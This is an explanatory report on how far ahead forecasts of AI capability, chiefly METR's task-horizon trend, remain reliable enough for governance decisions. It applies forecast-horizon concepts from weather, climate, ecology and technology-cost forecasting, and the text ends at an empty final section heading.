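# How long forecasts of AI capability stay reliable enough to guide governance

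## Capability trends and what it means for a forecast to be reliable

A capability forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by some later date, such as finish a software project that takes a person a week or break into a computer network unaided. Forecasters survey experts, run prediction markets, model the growth of computing power, or measure how successive AI models have improved and then extend the trend. The trend method is the easiest to check because anyone with the models' scores can redo the arithmetic.

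Governments and AI companies need forecasts because safeguards take time to build. A company that waits for a model to show a dangerous skill before starting on the safeguard will finish it late, and a parliament is even slower. How far ahead governments and companies can rely on a forecast depends partly on how the underlying trend came about and partly on what they have to decide.

### From test scores to a trend line

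The main example comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted one score that would work for both a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025, so they based it on how long tasks take people. A model's task horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR calls this the "time horizon", but this report uses "task horizon" to avoid confusion with the horizon of a forecast.

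The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to hold a password, and the longest take many hours. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours attempting most of the tasks, and for most tasks the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length. These people had the skill but little of the background, so an "hour" on this scale is an hour of a capable newcomer's time. On a handful of issues from METR's own code, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

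AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. Their success rate falls as tasks get longer, and for each model the team fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to that fall:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The fit estimates $\beta$ and $h$ for each model. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, so $h$ is the task horizon. For OpenAI's o1, $h$ was about 39 minutes.

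Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. The team also computed the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time and found it four to six times shorter. A model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. The 80% horizon grew at nearly the same rate, though, doubling every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizon.

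The team plotted the logarithm of each model's task horizon against its release date. On this scale, steady doubling appears as a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a task horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The line fitted to frontier models (the most capable of their day) shows the task horizon doubling every 207 days, or growing about 3.4-fold each year. The team then resampled its tasks and runs 10,000 times to see how much this estimate varied, and 95% of the resulting doubling times were between 166 and 240 days.

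Extending the line means counting doublings. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it would reach 167 hours, a working month, in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The statistics resemble item response theory, which examiners use to put candidates who sat different papers on one scale. Epoch uses the pattern of results to estimate a single ability score for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark. METR's method borrows from the same theory, but Kwa and colleagues replaced the estimated difficulty with measured human time, so their results are in minutes. Epoch's results are in points on a scale set by convention, and its trend is a rise in points per year, with no doubling time. The index covers more kinds of ability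 than METR's measure and depends less on any one test, but its points are much harder to translate into human work.

### Lead time, tolerance and failure

The *lead time* of a forecast is the interval between the day someone makes it and the day it is about. The statistician Leonard Smith (2009) asked climate scientists on which scales of space and time they could make robust statements at all, and how those scales depend on lead time. The same question applies directly to forecasts of AI capability.

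Whether a forecast is reliable enough depends on the *tolerance*, the largest forecast error that a particular decision can bear. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the tolerance is naturally stated as a multiple, such as a factor of two. The *forecast horizon* is the longest lead time at which a forecasting method's expected error stays within the tolerance. The horizon describes a method over many uses, while a single forecast has a *time-to-failure*, the time until its error first exceeds the tolerance. Nobody knows that time in advance, so it has a probability distribution. Similarly, a make of light bulb has a rated life, but individual bulbs burn out at different times.

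Whether a forecast counts as reliable depends heavily on the tolerance for error. Suppose that in April 2025 an analyst starts from o3's task horizon of 110 minutes and assumes that it doubles every 207 days. The forecast for April 2027, two years ahead, is about 21 hours. If the horizon instead doubles every 143 days, the rate Kwa and colleagues found when they used only models from 2024, it would reach about 63 hours by then, three times the forecast.

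A testing institute wants to know whether to pay now for test tasks that take a person longer than an eight-hour day. It should do so whether the task horizon is 21 hours, as forecast, or 63 hours, so the error doesn't change its decision. A ministry has to enforce a licensing duty on any model with a task horizon above 40 hours, and must decide whether to hire inspectors before April 2027. It can wait if the horizon is 21 hours, but will have waited too long if the horizon turns out to be 63 hours. The ministry could tolerate an underestimate by a factor of at most 1.9, while the institute could tolerate any underestimate (an overestimate would start to hurt it at a factor of about 2.6).

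The time to failure likewise depends on how much error is acceptable. With these two growth rates, the forecast is off by a factor of two after about 15 months and by a factor of ten after a little over four years. We can say how long the forecast stays reliable only once we know which decision it will guide, because that determines how much error is acceptable.

Decision-makers differ in their priorities as well as their tolerance for error, and a better forecast would not settle disagreements that come from those priorities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American policy institute RAND, points out that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still make different choices, because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

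### Three senses of "reliable"

Climate scientists faced this problem earlier, when governments began asking them for detailed local predictions to plan by. Smith and Petersen (2014), in *Variations on Reliability*, observed that people who call a finding reliable often mean only that it is statistically reliable, though other meanings can matter more to a decision. Petersen and Smith, in *Reframing the Reliability of Models*, a workshop draft, wrote that "reliability must be understood as reliability for a purpose". It follows that one can only call a particular finding reliable for a particular use, rather than calling a model reliable in general.

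Statistical reliability is the extent to which a model yields accurate results in a given domain. Petersen and Smith distinguish accuracy, which is closeness to the true value, from precision, which is the closeness of results to one another. METR's interval of 166 to 240 days mostly measures precision, because it shows how much the estimated doubling time changes when the team resamples its tasks and runs. Resampling past data cannot show whether the next three years will follow any rate in that interval, which is a question of accuracy. Writing alone about climate simulation, Petersen explains that the climate has one history and allows no repeated trials, so accuracy about the past does not establish accuracy about the future. The same limit applies to AI progress, which also has only one history and a much shorter record.

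Because statistical reliability cannot be assessed for the future, Petersen and Smith add methodological reliability, the quality of the procedure given its purpose. They suggest judging it by the theoretical basis, the empirical basis, comparison with other simulations, and acceptance among peers and more widely. The task-horizon trend meets some of these criteria better than others. Its empirical basis is fairly good, since Kwa and colleagues found that data from 2023 to 2025, excluding the very short tasks, agree with the trend since 2019. They also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems, and again found exponential growth, but with a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the time estimates for the easiest SWE-bench problems are too low. The comparison therefore supports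 exponential growth but leaves the rate uncertain. The theoretical basis is the weakest part, because the exponential is a pattern that fits the data, without an underlying theory comparable to the physics in a climate model.

Smith and Petersen define public reliability as the extent to which other people trust scientists, and modellers in particular, in passages from their chapter's manuscript that the climate scientist Judith Curry reprinted on her blog (Curry, in *Reflection on reliability of climate models*). They worry that if scientists seem to hide uncertainties, people will stop trusting them and will come to distrust even their solid findings. In AI, the obvious threat to trust is that the companies with the most to gain also hold much of the evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Readers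 may want to apply the same test to the RAND report itself, which discloses that language models did the primary drafting while researchers directed, checked and revised the work.

A forecast can easily be reliable in one of these senses but not in another. Policymakers should worry most about a narrow interval that everyone trusts but that comes from a method unsuited to the decision.

### Wrong numbers and wrong shapes

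A straight line on a logarithmic scale has two parameters, its level and its slope. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about their values, and doubt about the slope can matter much more. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and doubles every 218 days, reaching a working month after 4.8 years. Overstating the starting level by a factor of two would delay that date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

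Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether a straight line is the right form. The same paper lists reasons it might not be. Developers have recently trained models to take long sequences of actions, which may have given a one-time boost that fades. Limits on computing power could bend the line down, and AI systems that take over part of AI research could bend it up. A system able to do every task that human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite task horizon, so a trend that ends in such a system must at some point grow faster than any exponential. No choice of level and slope reproduces that growth, so a more careful fit does not remove structural error.

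Petersen and Smith list model structure and model parameters as separate sources of uncertainty, and they note that scientists who give a statistical range often assume, without saying so, that the model describes the real system adequately. Kwa and colleagues, by contrast, state that their two-year interval for when AI will complete tasks that take a person a working month leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the test tasks resemble real work. They write that these omissions account for most of their uncertainty. The interval therefore covers only the smaller part of the uncertainty, which they could measure from the data.

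Smith and Petersen use the term "relevant dominant uncertainty" for the uncertainty most likely to change a decision-maker's conclusion. In the manuscript passages that Curry reprinted, they compare a scientist who ignores it to someone who gives a pilot a detailed probability distribution for the fuel needed to cross the Atlantic when there is a good chance that metal fatigue will take the wings off. The philosopher Roman Frigg gives an example from his work with Smith and others. Climate modellers had published a probability of 0.5 that London's summer rainfall in 2080 would be 20% to 30% lower under a medium emission scenario. Every current climate model has known systematic errors, and Frigg warns in *Climate Change* that basing policy on such probabilities can mislead. A median date of mid-2029 for working-month AI deserves the same caution, and probably more, because so little theory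 supports the trend line.

The distinction matters in practice because measured AI trends have sped up since 2024. In METR's 2025 data, o3 was above the long-run trend line by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006). The old slope could have been somewhat too low, or the trend could have broken. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster rate because it was based on only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. If it continued, though, AI able to do tasks that take a person a working month would arrive around 2027 instead of mid-2029. Laws and company safety policies take months or years to write and then have to work for several more years, so a rule drafted in 2025 would have to work whether that AI arrived in 2027 or in 2029.

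## Time-to-failure in simulation, and whether the idea fits AI trends

People who simulate the weather, the climate and wildlife populations have developed several exact measures of how far ahead they can trust their models. Lyapunov time describes how fast a small error in the starting conditions grows. Shadowing time describes how long a model can stay close to what happened, even from the best possible start. Ecologists' forecast horizon includes every kind of error, but someone must first decide how much error is too much. A line drawn through AI test scores meets only some of the assumptions behind each measure. Nobody seems to have published an agreed time-to-failure for an AI trend, so the figures for AI below are illustrative arithmetic.

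### Lyapunov time and errors at the start

A system is chaotic if almost identical starting states lead to very different futures, as they do in the atmosphere. Meteorologists cannot measure today's weather exactly, so their model always starts from a state that is slightly wrong. While the error is small, it grows exponentially on average:

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the error at the start, $\delta(t)$ is the error after time $t$, and $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the rate of growth. The Lyapunov time is $1/\lambda$, the time in which the error grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). If a user can bear an error of at most $\Delta$, the forecast fails after

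$$t_\Delta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

*Model error in weather forecasting* (Orrell, Smith and colleagues, 2001) uses a doubling time of 2.5 days for small errors in the state of the atmosphere. That makes $\lambda$ about 0.28 per day and the Lyapunov time about 3.6 days. Suppose a model's starting temperatures are wrong by half a degree and a user can tolerate an error of four degrees. The error reaches that limit after three doublings, or 7.5 days. Halving the starting error would add only 2.5 days, and instruments ten times as accurate would add about eight.

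The Lyapunov time is about 5 million years for the solar system but only 36 days for the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion. Chaos does not prevent forecasting as long as the lead time is short compared with the system's Lyapunov time.

Forecasters also handle errors at the start well, by running the model from many slightly different starting states (an ensemble) and treating the spread of results as a probability distribution. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) even call this sensitivity, popularly known as the butterfly effect, a solved problem. But ensembles work only if the equations are right. The same is true of a Lyapunov time calculated from a model, since a bad model can have a very long Lyapunov time.

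### Shadowing time and errors in the model

A forecast can go wrong because of an error in the starting state or a flaw in the model, and the size of the forecast error does not show which. A shadowing test separates the two. The tester draws a band around the observed course of events, about as wide as the measurement uncertainty, and searches for the starting state that keeps the model inside the band longest. The length of that run is the shadowing time. If it is short, the problem is in the model, and better measurements of the starting state will not fix it.

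Orrell and colleagues demonstrated this with the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's three equations from 1963, the standard toy example of chaos. They set one constant to 28.0 in the version that served as the truth and to 28.1 in the model. They started 500 runs of the model within 0.01 of the true state. After 0.04 units of time some runs were still that close to the truth, but after 0.08 none were. With the correct constant, some runs stayed close throughout.

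Searching for the best run of a full weather model takes a lot of computing, so the team derived a shortcut. They put the model back on the observed path every few hours, recorded how far it moved off each time, and added up these departures, taking their directions into account. They call the size of the sum the drift, $d(\tau)$, over a time $\tau$. On average, the radius $r$ within which a model can shadow for that long is at least about half the drift:

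$$r(\tau) \gtrsim \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(\tau)$$

The factor of one half appears because the best run can start on one side of the observed path, drift across it, and end equally far away on the other side.

The team applied the rule to the model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts then used for its daily forecasts. They measured error in units of energy that combine wind and temperature. The drift after six hours was 138, and half of that is 69. They wanted the model to stay within a radius of 45, the typical size of the changes that the centre made to the starting state to produce its ensembles. The model therefore could not shadow the real weather for even six hours, and the team put the limit at about four.

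The drift after 24 hours was 315, a little over twice the six-hour figure in four times the time. Growth of this kind is close to a square root, quick at first and then slower, while chaotic error starts slowly and speeds up. The explanation lies in the directions of the errors. Each day's error was at almost a right angle to that of the day before, and such errors add up like the steps of a random walk. Orrell and colleagues wrote the drift after $t$ hours as

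$$d(t) = d_m\sqrt{\frac{t}{24}\,(1+2c_m) - 2c_m}$$

where $d_m$ is the average drift over one day (315) and $c_m$ is the average cosine of the angle between the errors of consecutive days (0.081, where zero would be a right angle). With only these two numbers the formula matched the size of the actual forecast errors out to about three days. The team estimated that the chaotic growth of earlier errors would catch up with the model's own error after about five days.

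The study compared forecasts from only five starting dates and measured drift over a single 100-day period. On a narrower measure, the height of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere, the square-root pattern usually dominated for only a day or so. The study is good evidence that model error *can* outweigh chaos at short lead times, but not that errors generally follow a square-root pattern. A weather forecast with a shadowing time of four hours can also stay useful for longer than that, because most users can tolerate errors far larger than 45 of these units.

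*Examining the Fidelity of Climate model via Shadowing Time*, a conference abstract by Smith and Du (2015), proposed using the method to find out how soon the real climate will do something that today's models cannot predict, which is close to a forecast's time-to-failure. Smith and Du would find out why a model stops shadowing the past, for example because it lacks some feedback, and then judge when the same gap will make it irrelevant to the future. They warn of "severe limits" on what such experiments can reveal about predictions, though they know of few better guides.

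### The forecast horizon in ecology

A forester who is planning a harvest needs to know the total error and whether it is small enough. In *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited*, Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) turned this into a procedure, building on work by Petchey and colleagues, who brought the concept into ecology in 2015. The forecaster chooses a score for the error, a reference to compare the forecast with, and a tolerance $\varrho$. If the score is the absolute error, the horizon is the first time at which the forecast $\hat Y_t$ differs from the reference $Y_t$ by more than the tolerance:

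$$\hat h = \min\{\,t : |\hat Y_t - Y_t| > \varrho\,\}$$

This formula gives the time-to-failure of a single forecast, or the forecast horizon of the method if we first average the error over many forecasts.

Wesselkamp and colleagues distinguish three horizons by their reference. For the *actual* horizon the reference is what people later observed, so every source of error counts. For the *potential* horizon the forecaster pretends that the model is perfect and measures only how far an ensemble spreads, which gives an upper limit on how far ahead the model could ever be useful. The *relative* horizon is the lead time at which the model stops beating a simple benchmark, such as the long-term average or the assumption that nothing changes. Its score is

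$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute error of the model}}{\text{mean absolute error of the benchmark}}$$

and the horizon ends when the skill falls below zero.

The tolerance can come from a statistical test or from the forecast's intended use. In models that couple land and atmosphere, an error of more than three kelvin in soil temperature makes the interaction between the two unstable, so modellers have a physical reason to set the tolerance there. Wesselkamp and colleagues note that ecologists still rarely report a horizon, which leaves users to guess how far ahead a forecast is reliable.

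### Weather-like and climate-like tasks

Forecasters can estimate the actual horizon only where forecasts come due often enough to be checked. Thompson and Smith call a forecasting task *weather-like* if it offers many chances to compare the model with what happened. A meteorological office, for example, makes the same kind of forecast every day with much the same model, so it can work out how good its forecasts are at each lead time, in each season and for each type of weather.

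In a *climate-like* task, the outcome arrives too late to help with the decision. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 before building a sea wall. Forecasters can only test how well the model reproduces the past and ask experts how far to trust it beyond that. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used such expert judgment when it gave the range from its climate models a lower probability than the models implied.

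Thompson and Smith write that for weather-like tasks, one can often determine a "timescale of applicability" for a forecast. They give an example from their work with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that releases money before a disaster strikes. After an alert, the network takes 72 hours to decide whether to pay and for what. Forecasters can predict a heatwave in Pakistan with reasonable confidence several days ahead, which is long enough to complete that process and still protect people. For some other hazards, Thompson and Smith expect the forecast to contain almost no information at the lead time the charities need. Telling the charities this is also useful, because they can then stop waiting for the forecast and decide on other grounds.

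A forecast can fail even if the model has done well at a weather-like task in the past, because of what Thompson and Smith call a Big Surprise, an event that matters to the decision and that the model cannot produce. Such an event makes all the model's probabilities unreliable, since they depended on the model being adequate. A forecaster can report how likely a Big Surprise seems, but that estimate has to come from outside the model.

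### The hawkmoth dispute

In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model compromises the probabilities that decision-makers would take from it. On their account, a nearly correct model does not always give nearly correct probabilities. Thompson had earlier named this the hawkmoth effect, after a moth that is better camouflaged than a butterfly.

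Their main example is a fish pond. Let $r_t$ be the density of fish in week $t$ as a share of the most that the pond can hold. An apprentice forecaster believes that the population follows

$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t)$$

while the true law is

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,4r_t(1-r_t) + \varepsilon\,\tfrac{16}{5}\,r_t\,(1-2r_t^2+r_t^3), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

Over one week, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting values close to the true one through both formulas. The two resulting distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they had almost nothing in common, and the apprentice gave high probabilities to densities that did not occur. They repeated this with 2,048 different starting distributions. At eight weeks, the apprentice's probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about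 a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the original example.

The apprentice then opens a casino and takes bets on the pond's density four weeks ahead, at odds that match his probabilities. His customers know no more than he does. Each stakes a tenth of his wealth on every outcome whose stated probability lies in a certain range. The team ran this casino from each of the 2,048 starting distributions with a capital of £1,000,000. Most of the casinos went bankrupt after a few rounds, and the last one closed after 40. The four-week forecast had looked close to the truth on a chart, but its errors were still large enough to ruin someone who had to quote exact odds on 32 outcomes.

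For this pond, the apprentice's distribution and the true one grew more alike again at 16 and 32 weeks, as both settled into a long-run pattern. So a forecast that has failed by the ecologists' definition may become accurate again later, although Frigg and colleagues warn against expecting that in other systems.

Frigg and colleagues used the mathematics of structural stability to extend their argument from one pond to nonlinear models in general. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if small changes to its equations change its trajectories only a little. Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should have to show that it is structurally stable. But they admit that they know of no rigorous proof that probabilities diverge whenever a model lacks structural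 stability, and they call that step a plausibility assumption.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have criticized this step for years. *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (Winsberg and Goodwin, 2016) treats the case as an argument by analogy from toy systems to climate models. It argues that differences between the two weaken the analogy and that most of the claims are overstated.

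*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) examines the mathematics of structural stability, which is an extremely strict condition because *every* sufficiently similar system must stay close for all time. One similar system that drifts away is enough to violate it, even if that system does not drift far. A model can therefore lack structural stability and still predict very well, as models of the solar system do. Chaos is a much stronger property than a lack of structural stability, because it makes almost all nearby starting states diverge, at a calculable rate.

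Nabergall and colleagues also argue that the pond example is unintentionally rigged. In it, two formulas count as close if their results differ little after one step, and they prove that adding a small enough multiple of any function to a formula still passes that test. Some of the resulting models will diverge quickly and others never will, so one bad example doesn't show how common bad cases are. They also found an error in another paper by Frigg's group, which used a slightly different version of the true law and again reported a largest one-week difference of 0.005. The correct figure was 0.04.

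Frigg and Smith (2022) replied in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail, so the dispute is still open. Bschir and Braunack-Mayer take a middle position in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*. They think Frigg's group underrates the statistical tools for handling uncertainty about a model, but they accept that the group has identified serious limits for climate models.

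The critics have the better case on the general claim, because Frigg and colleagues concede that they have no proof of it. The pond example still shows that a nearly correct model can give badly misleading probabilities, and that running it from an ensemble of starting states doesn't reveal the problem. Nabergall and colleagues accept that model error sometimes ruins a forecast before chaos does. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached land in 2012, the European model predicted very accurately that it would strike New York, while the American model predicted that it would head out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues attribute the difference more to the models' structure than to their starting data, and conclude that one has to examine the evidence case by case. Even without a general proof, somebody who wants to base a policy on a model can reasonably ask for its record at the relevant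 lead time.

### Errors in a trend line are not chaotic

The usual AI forecast extends a line through past scores, with no equations of motion that could magnify a small error. Suppose that o3's true task horizon in April 2025 was 55 minutes rather than 110. With a doubling time of 207 days, the forecast for April 2027 falls from about 21 hours to about 10.5. The error is still a factor of two, so it has not grown on the logarithmic scale that suits such a trend, and the line has no finite Lyapunov time. AI research itself may well be sensitive to small accidents, such as who joins which company, but nobody has equations for calculating how fast their effects grow, so a "Lyapunov time of AI progress" would be only a metaphor.

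The strict form of the hawkmoth effect does not apply to a straight line either. In the pond, a tiny error grew because the same formula acted on its own output every week. A straight line has no such loop, and its structural errors are unlikely to be tiny anyway. Nabergall and colleagues distinguish infinitesimal errors in a model from known omissions, and they use the ozone hole to show how much an omission can matter. Climate models could not have produced the hole from any starting state until scientists added the chemistry that takes place on polar clouds. The straight line also has known omissions, including the shortage of computing power and the automation of AI research that Kwa and colleagues worry about.

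Such an omission can make a forecast fail even without chaos. Suppose that the task horizon doubles in 207 days and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. This curve is identical to an ordinary exponential during the first doubling. It is twice as high after about 2.4 years and reaches infinity after 5.7 years, when the ordinary exponential has doubled ten times. An analyst with data from the first year would struggle to tell the two curves apart. Both sides in the hawkmoth dispute could agree that a forecast for the sixth year should not depend on choosing the right curve.

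Shadowing carries over better, because we can check whether some version of any curve passes close to all the data. It also shows why a good fit to the past can make a forecast look more reliable than it is. If the assumed doubling time is 207 days and the true one is 143, a forecast that starts at the correct level takes about 15 months to become too low by a factor of two. An analyst who draws the line afterwards can choose its level. A line that starts a factor of two too high stays within tolerance for 30 months, until it is a factor of two too low. This is the rule of half the drift again, on a logarithmic scale. The time a line can shadow the past is therefore an upper limit on how long a forecast with the same slope would have lasted, and in this example the real forecast lasted half as long.

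### One history and few trials

Orrell and colleagues had a hundred days of one-day errors. Kwa and colleagues' task-horizon data run from 2019 to 2025, long enough for six one-year forecasts, three two-year forecasts or one five-year forecast without overlap. Overlapping forecasts add less evidence than the same number of non-overlapping ones, because a single unexpected jump in capability makes them all wrong.

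Other benchmarks provide more data but few independent trials. Most of them test the same AI models, whose developers draw on the same growth in computing power and the same published methods. If investment in AI collapsed, progress on many benchmarks would slow at about the same time.

The shortage matters most for the time-to-failure, because analysts need many failures to estimate its distribution. The long-run task-horizon trend has only one possible failure, the faster growth since 2024. No statistical method can recover a distribution from one uncertain failure, so any such distribution for an AI trend has to rely on judgement or on the records of other technologies.

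AI forecasting therefore resembles weather forecasting at short lead times and climate projection at long ones. Companies release new models every few months, so analysts can repeatedly score forecasts for the next quarter and learn from the results. Although a five-year forecast lacks the physics behind a climate projection, its outcome is known within a few years. That is too late to help design a policy but soon enough to help correct it.

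### Forecasts that change the outcome

Thompson and Smith advise modellers to ask whether their system is *reflexive*, meaning that it responds to forecasts about it. Unlike a storm, AI development is reflexive, because people who fund, conduct and regulate it read the forecasts.

Responses to a forecast can hasten or delay the outcome it predicts. If investors believe that AI will do a month's work by 2029, they may pay for the data centres that bring the date forward. A government that believes the same forecast may restrict training and delay it. Developers may also start to train their models for the kind of task that a well-known trend measures, which would raise scores faster than general ability. The strength of these effects is hard to estimate because we can't observe what would have happened if nobody had published the forecast.

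Acting on a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a forecast warns of dangerous capabilities within two years, and they do not arrive because a government acts on the warning. By the ecologists' formula the forecast has failed, even though it had the effect the forecasters hoped for. Recording such cases as failures would make the method look worse than it is and lead officials to ignore the next warning.

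Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by stating a condition. Wesselkamp and colleagues separate forecasts from *projections*, which depend on a scenario, and climate scientists tie their projections to assumptions about emissions. An AI forecaster could state that a forecast holds only if no government limits training runs and investment keeps growing at its current rate. If a government imposes a limit, the forecast becomes void instead of wrong. Forecasters have to write the condition down in advance, though, because otherwise they could excuse any miss by pointing to something that changed.

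### The tolerance has to come from the decision

The ecologists' procedure can be applied to AI almost unchanged. It needs only a forecast, a later measurement and an error tolerance, so it doesn't require chaos or a theory of how AI progresses. On an exponential trend, being wrong by a given factor matters equally at any level, so the natural score is the absolute difference between the logarithm of the forecast and the logarithm of the result.

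Beating a no-change forecast can be a real achievement in ecology, but it is far too easy for a quantity that triples every year. Suppose the no-change forecast for April 2027 is o3's task horizon of 110 minutes and the trend forecast is 21 hours. The trend forecast does better as long as the true figure is above about six hours, so it could be too high by a factor of 3.4 and still show positive skill. That is a larger error than the testing institute could tolerate. The trend forecast could also be too low by any amount and still beat the benchmark. It would do so even if the true figure were 600 hours, an error far too large for the licensing ministry. A fairer benchmark would be the trend as it stood a few years earlier, which would show whether the newest data improve the forecast.

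Researchers can thus use a relative horizon to choose between methods, but an official needs the actual horizon, calculated with an error tolerance based on the decision. For the ministry, that horizon is the longest lead time at which forecasts of this kind are typically too low by no more than a factor of 1.9. The ministry can estimate it only if it knows how fast the error in a trend forecast grows with lead time.

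## How error grows while a trend holds

Even if a trend never changes, forecasts made from it become less accurate as lead time grows. Progress is uneven from year to year, and a short record gives only a rough estimate of the slope. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the forecast error that these two problems cause together and checked it against the price histories of dozens of technologies. The licensing ministry can use that formula to convert the largest error it will tolerate into a maximum lead time in months.

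### A random walk with drift

Let $y_t$ be the base-2 logarithm of the task horizon in year $t$, so that a rise of one unit is one doubling. Farmer and Lafond wrote their model for the cost of a technology, but it works equally well for a quantity that grows:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_{t+1}$$

In a random walk with drift, each year adds $\mu$ doublings from the trend plus a random surprise $n$, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of $s$. Surprises are permanent because each year starts where the last one ended. Kwa and colleagues instead fitted a regression line, which treats the models as points scattered around a fixed line, so a lucky year has no effect on the next. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate price forecasts on average, especially at short lead times.

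A forecaster doesn't know $\mu$ and has to estimate it from the last $m$ yearly changes. Their average is the total rise divided by $m$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

She then extends this slope from the latest value over a lead time of $\tau$ years. Subtracting her forecast from the outcome leaves

$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + (n_{t+1} + \dots + n_{t+\tau})$$

The bracket on the right is noise that nobody could have foreseen. It contains $\tau$ independent surprises, each with variance $s^2$, so its variance is $\tau s^2$. The estimated slope is wrong by the average of $m$ past surprises, which has a variance of $s^2/m$. The forecast repeats that mistake every year, so after $\tau$ years the mistake is $\tau$ times as large and its variance $\tau^2$ times as large. Past and future surprises are independent, so the two variances add up:

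$$\text{error variance} = s^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Uncertainty about the slope accounts for $\tau/(\tau+m)$ of this variance. With seven yearly changes in the record, that share is an eighth for a forecast one year ahead, half at seven years and two thirds at fourteen. At short lead times, the typical error grows with the square root of the lead time, like the drift that Orrell and colleagues measured in a weather model. Once the lead time exceeds the length of the record, uncertainty about the slope outweighs the noise, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the lead time.

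Estimating the slope more precisely requires more years of data, not more frequent testing. The estimate $\hat\mu$ depends only on the first and last values, so an institute that tested models every month over the same seven years would learn more about $s$ but nothing more about $\mu$.

### Testing the formula on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond gathered yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, Japanese beer and many industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they started from different past years, estimated the slope of the trend from the five preceding yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the series. This method, called hindcasting, produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less.

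To compare volatile technologies with steady ones, they divided each error by the technology's estimated $s$. The squared errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted, even after a correction for having estimated $s$ from only five changes.

Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to surprises that persist, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They let part of each year's surprise carry over into the next:

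$$n_t = v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

where the $v$ are independent and $\theta$ sets how much carries over. With $\theta = 0.63$, the predicted errors agreed with the actual ones at nearly every lead time up to 20 years. They had chosen that value because it matched the errors, though, and the average of the values estimated from individual technologies was only about 0.25, too low to explain them. The agreement in size is therefore partly built in. The agreement in growth is better evidence, since they adjusted a single number and matched 20 lead times.

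The choice of technologies probably makes trend forecasting look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond selected technologies that improved over the complete data series, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. This excluded nuclear power, whose costs rose, and may have excluded technologies whose early progress stalled. But some of the 53 trends did change course, so the recorded errors include trend breaks as well as ordinary noise. Those breaks may partly explain why the errors were larger than the plain formula predicts.

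Forecasts of technology costs improve only slightly when they are based on cumulative production, a presumed cause of progress, instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on 51 of the same technologies. The production-based method uses an experience curve, also called Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Its advantage was small even though the test supplied the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have.

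A running total smooths out good and bad years, so cumulative production grew at an almost constant rate. If the rate were perfectly constant, forecasts based on production and forecasts based on dates would have the same error formula. If production speeds up, the part of the error variance that comes from the slope grows with the square of the new growth rate, so doubling the rate quadruples that part. Similarly, an AI forecast based on computing power would be little better than one based on dates while computing power grew steadily, and if that growth accelerated, an error in the slope would exceed the tolerance sooner.

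### From a tolerance to a horizon

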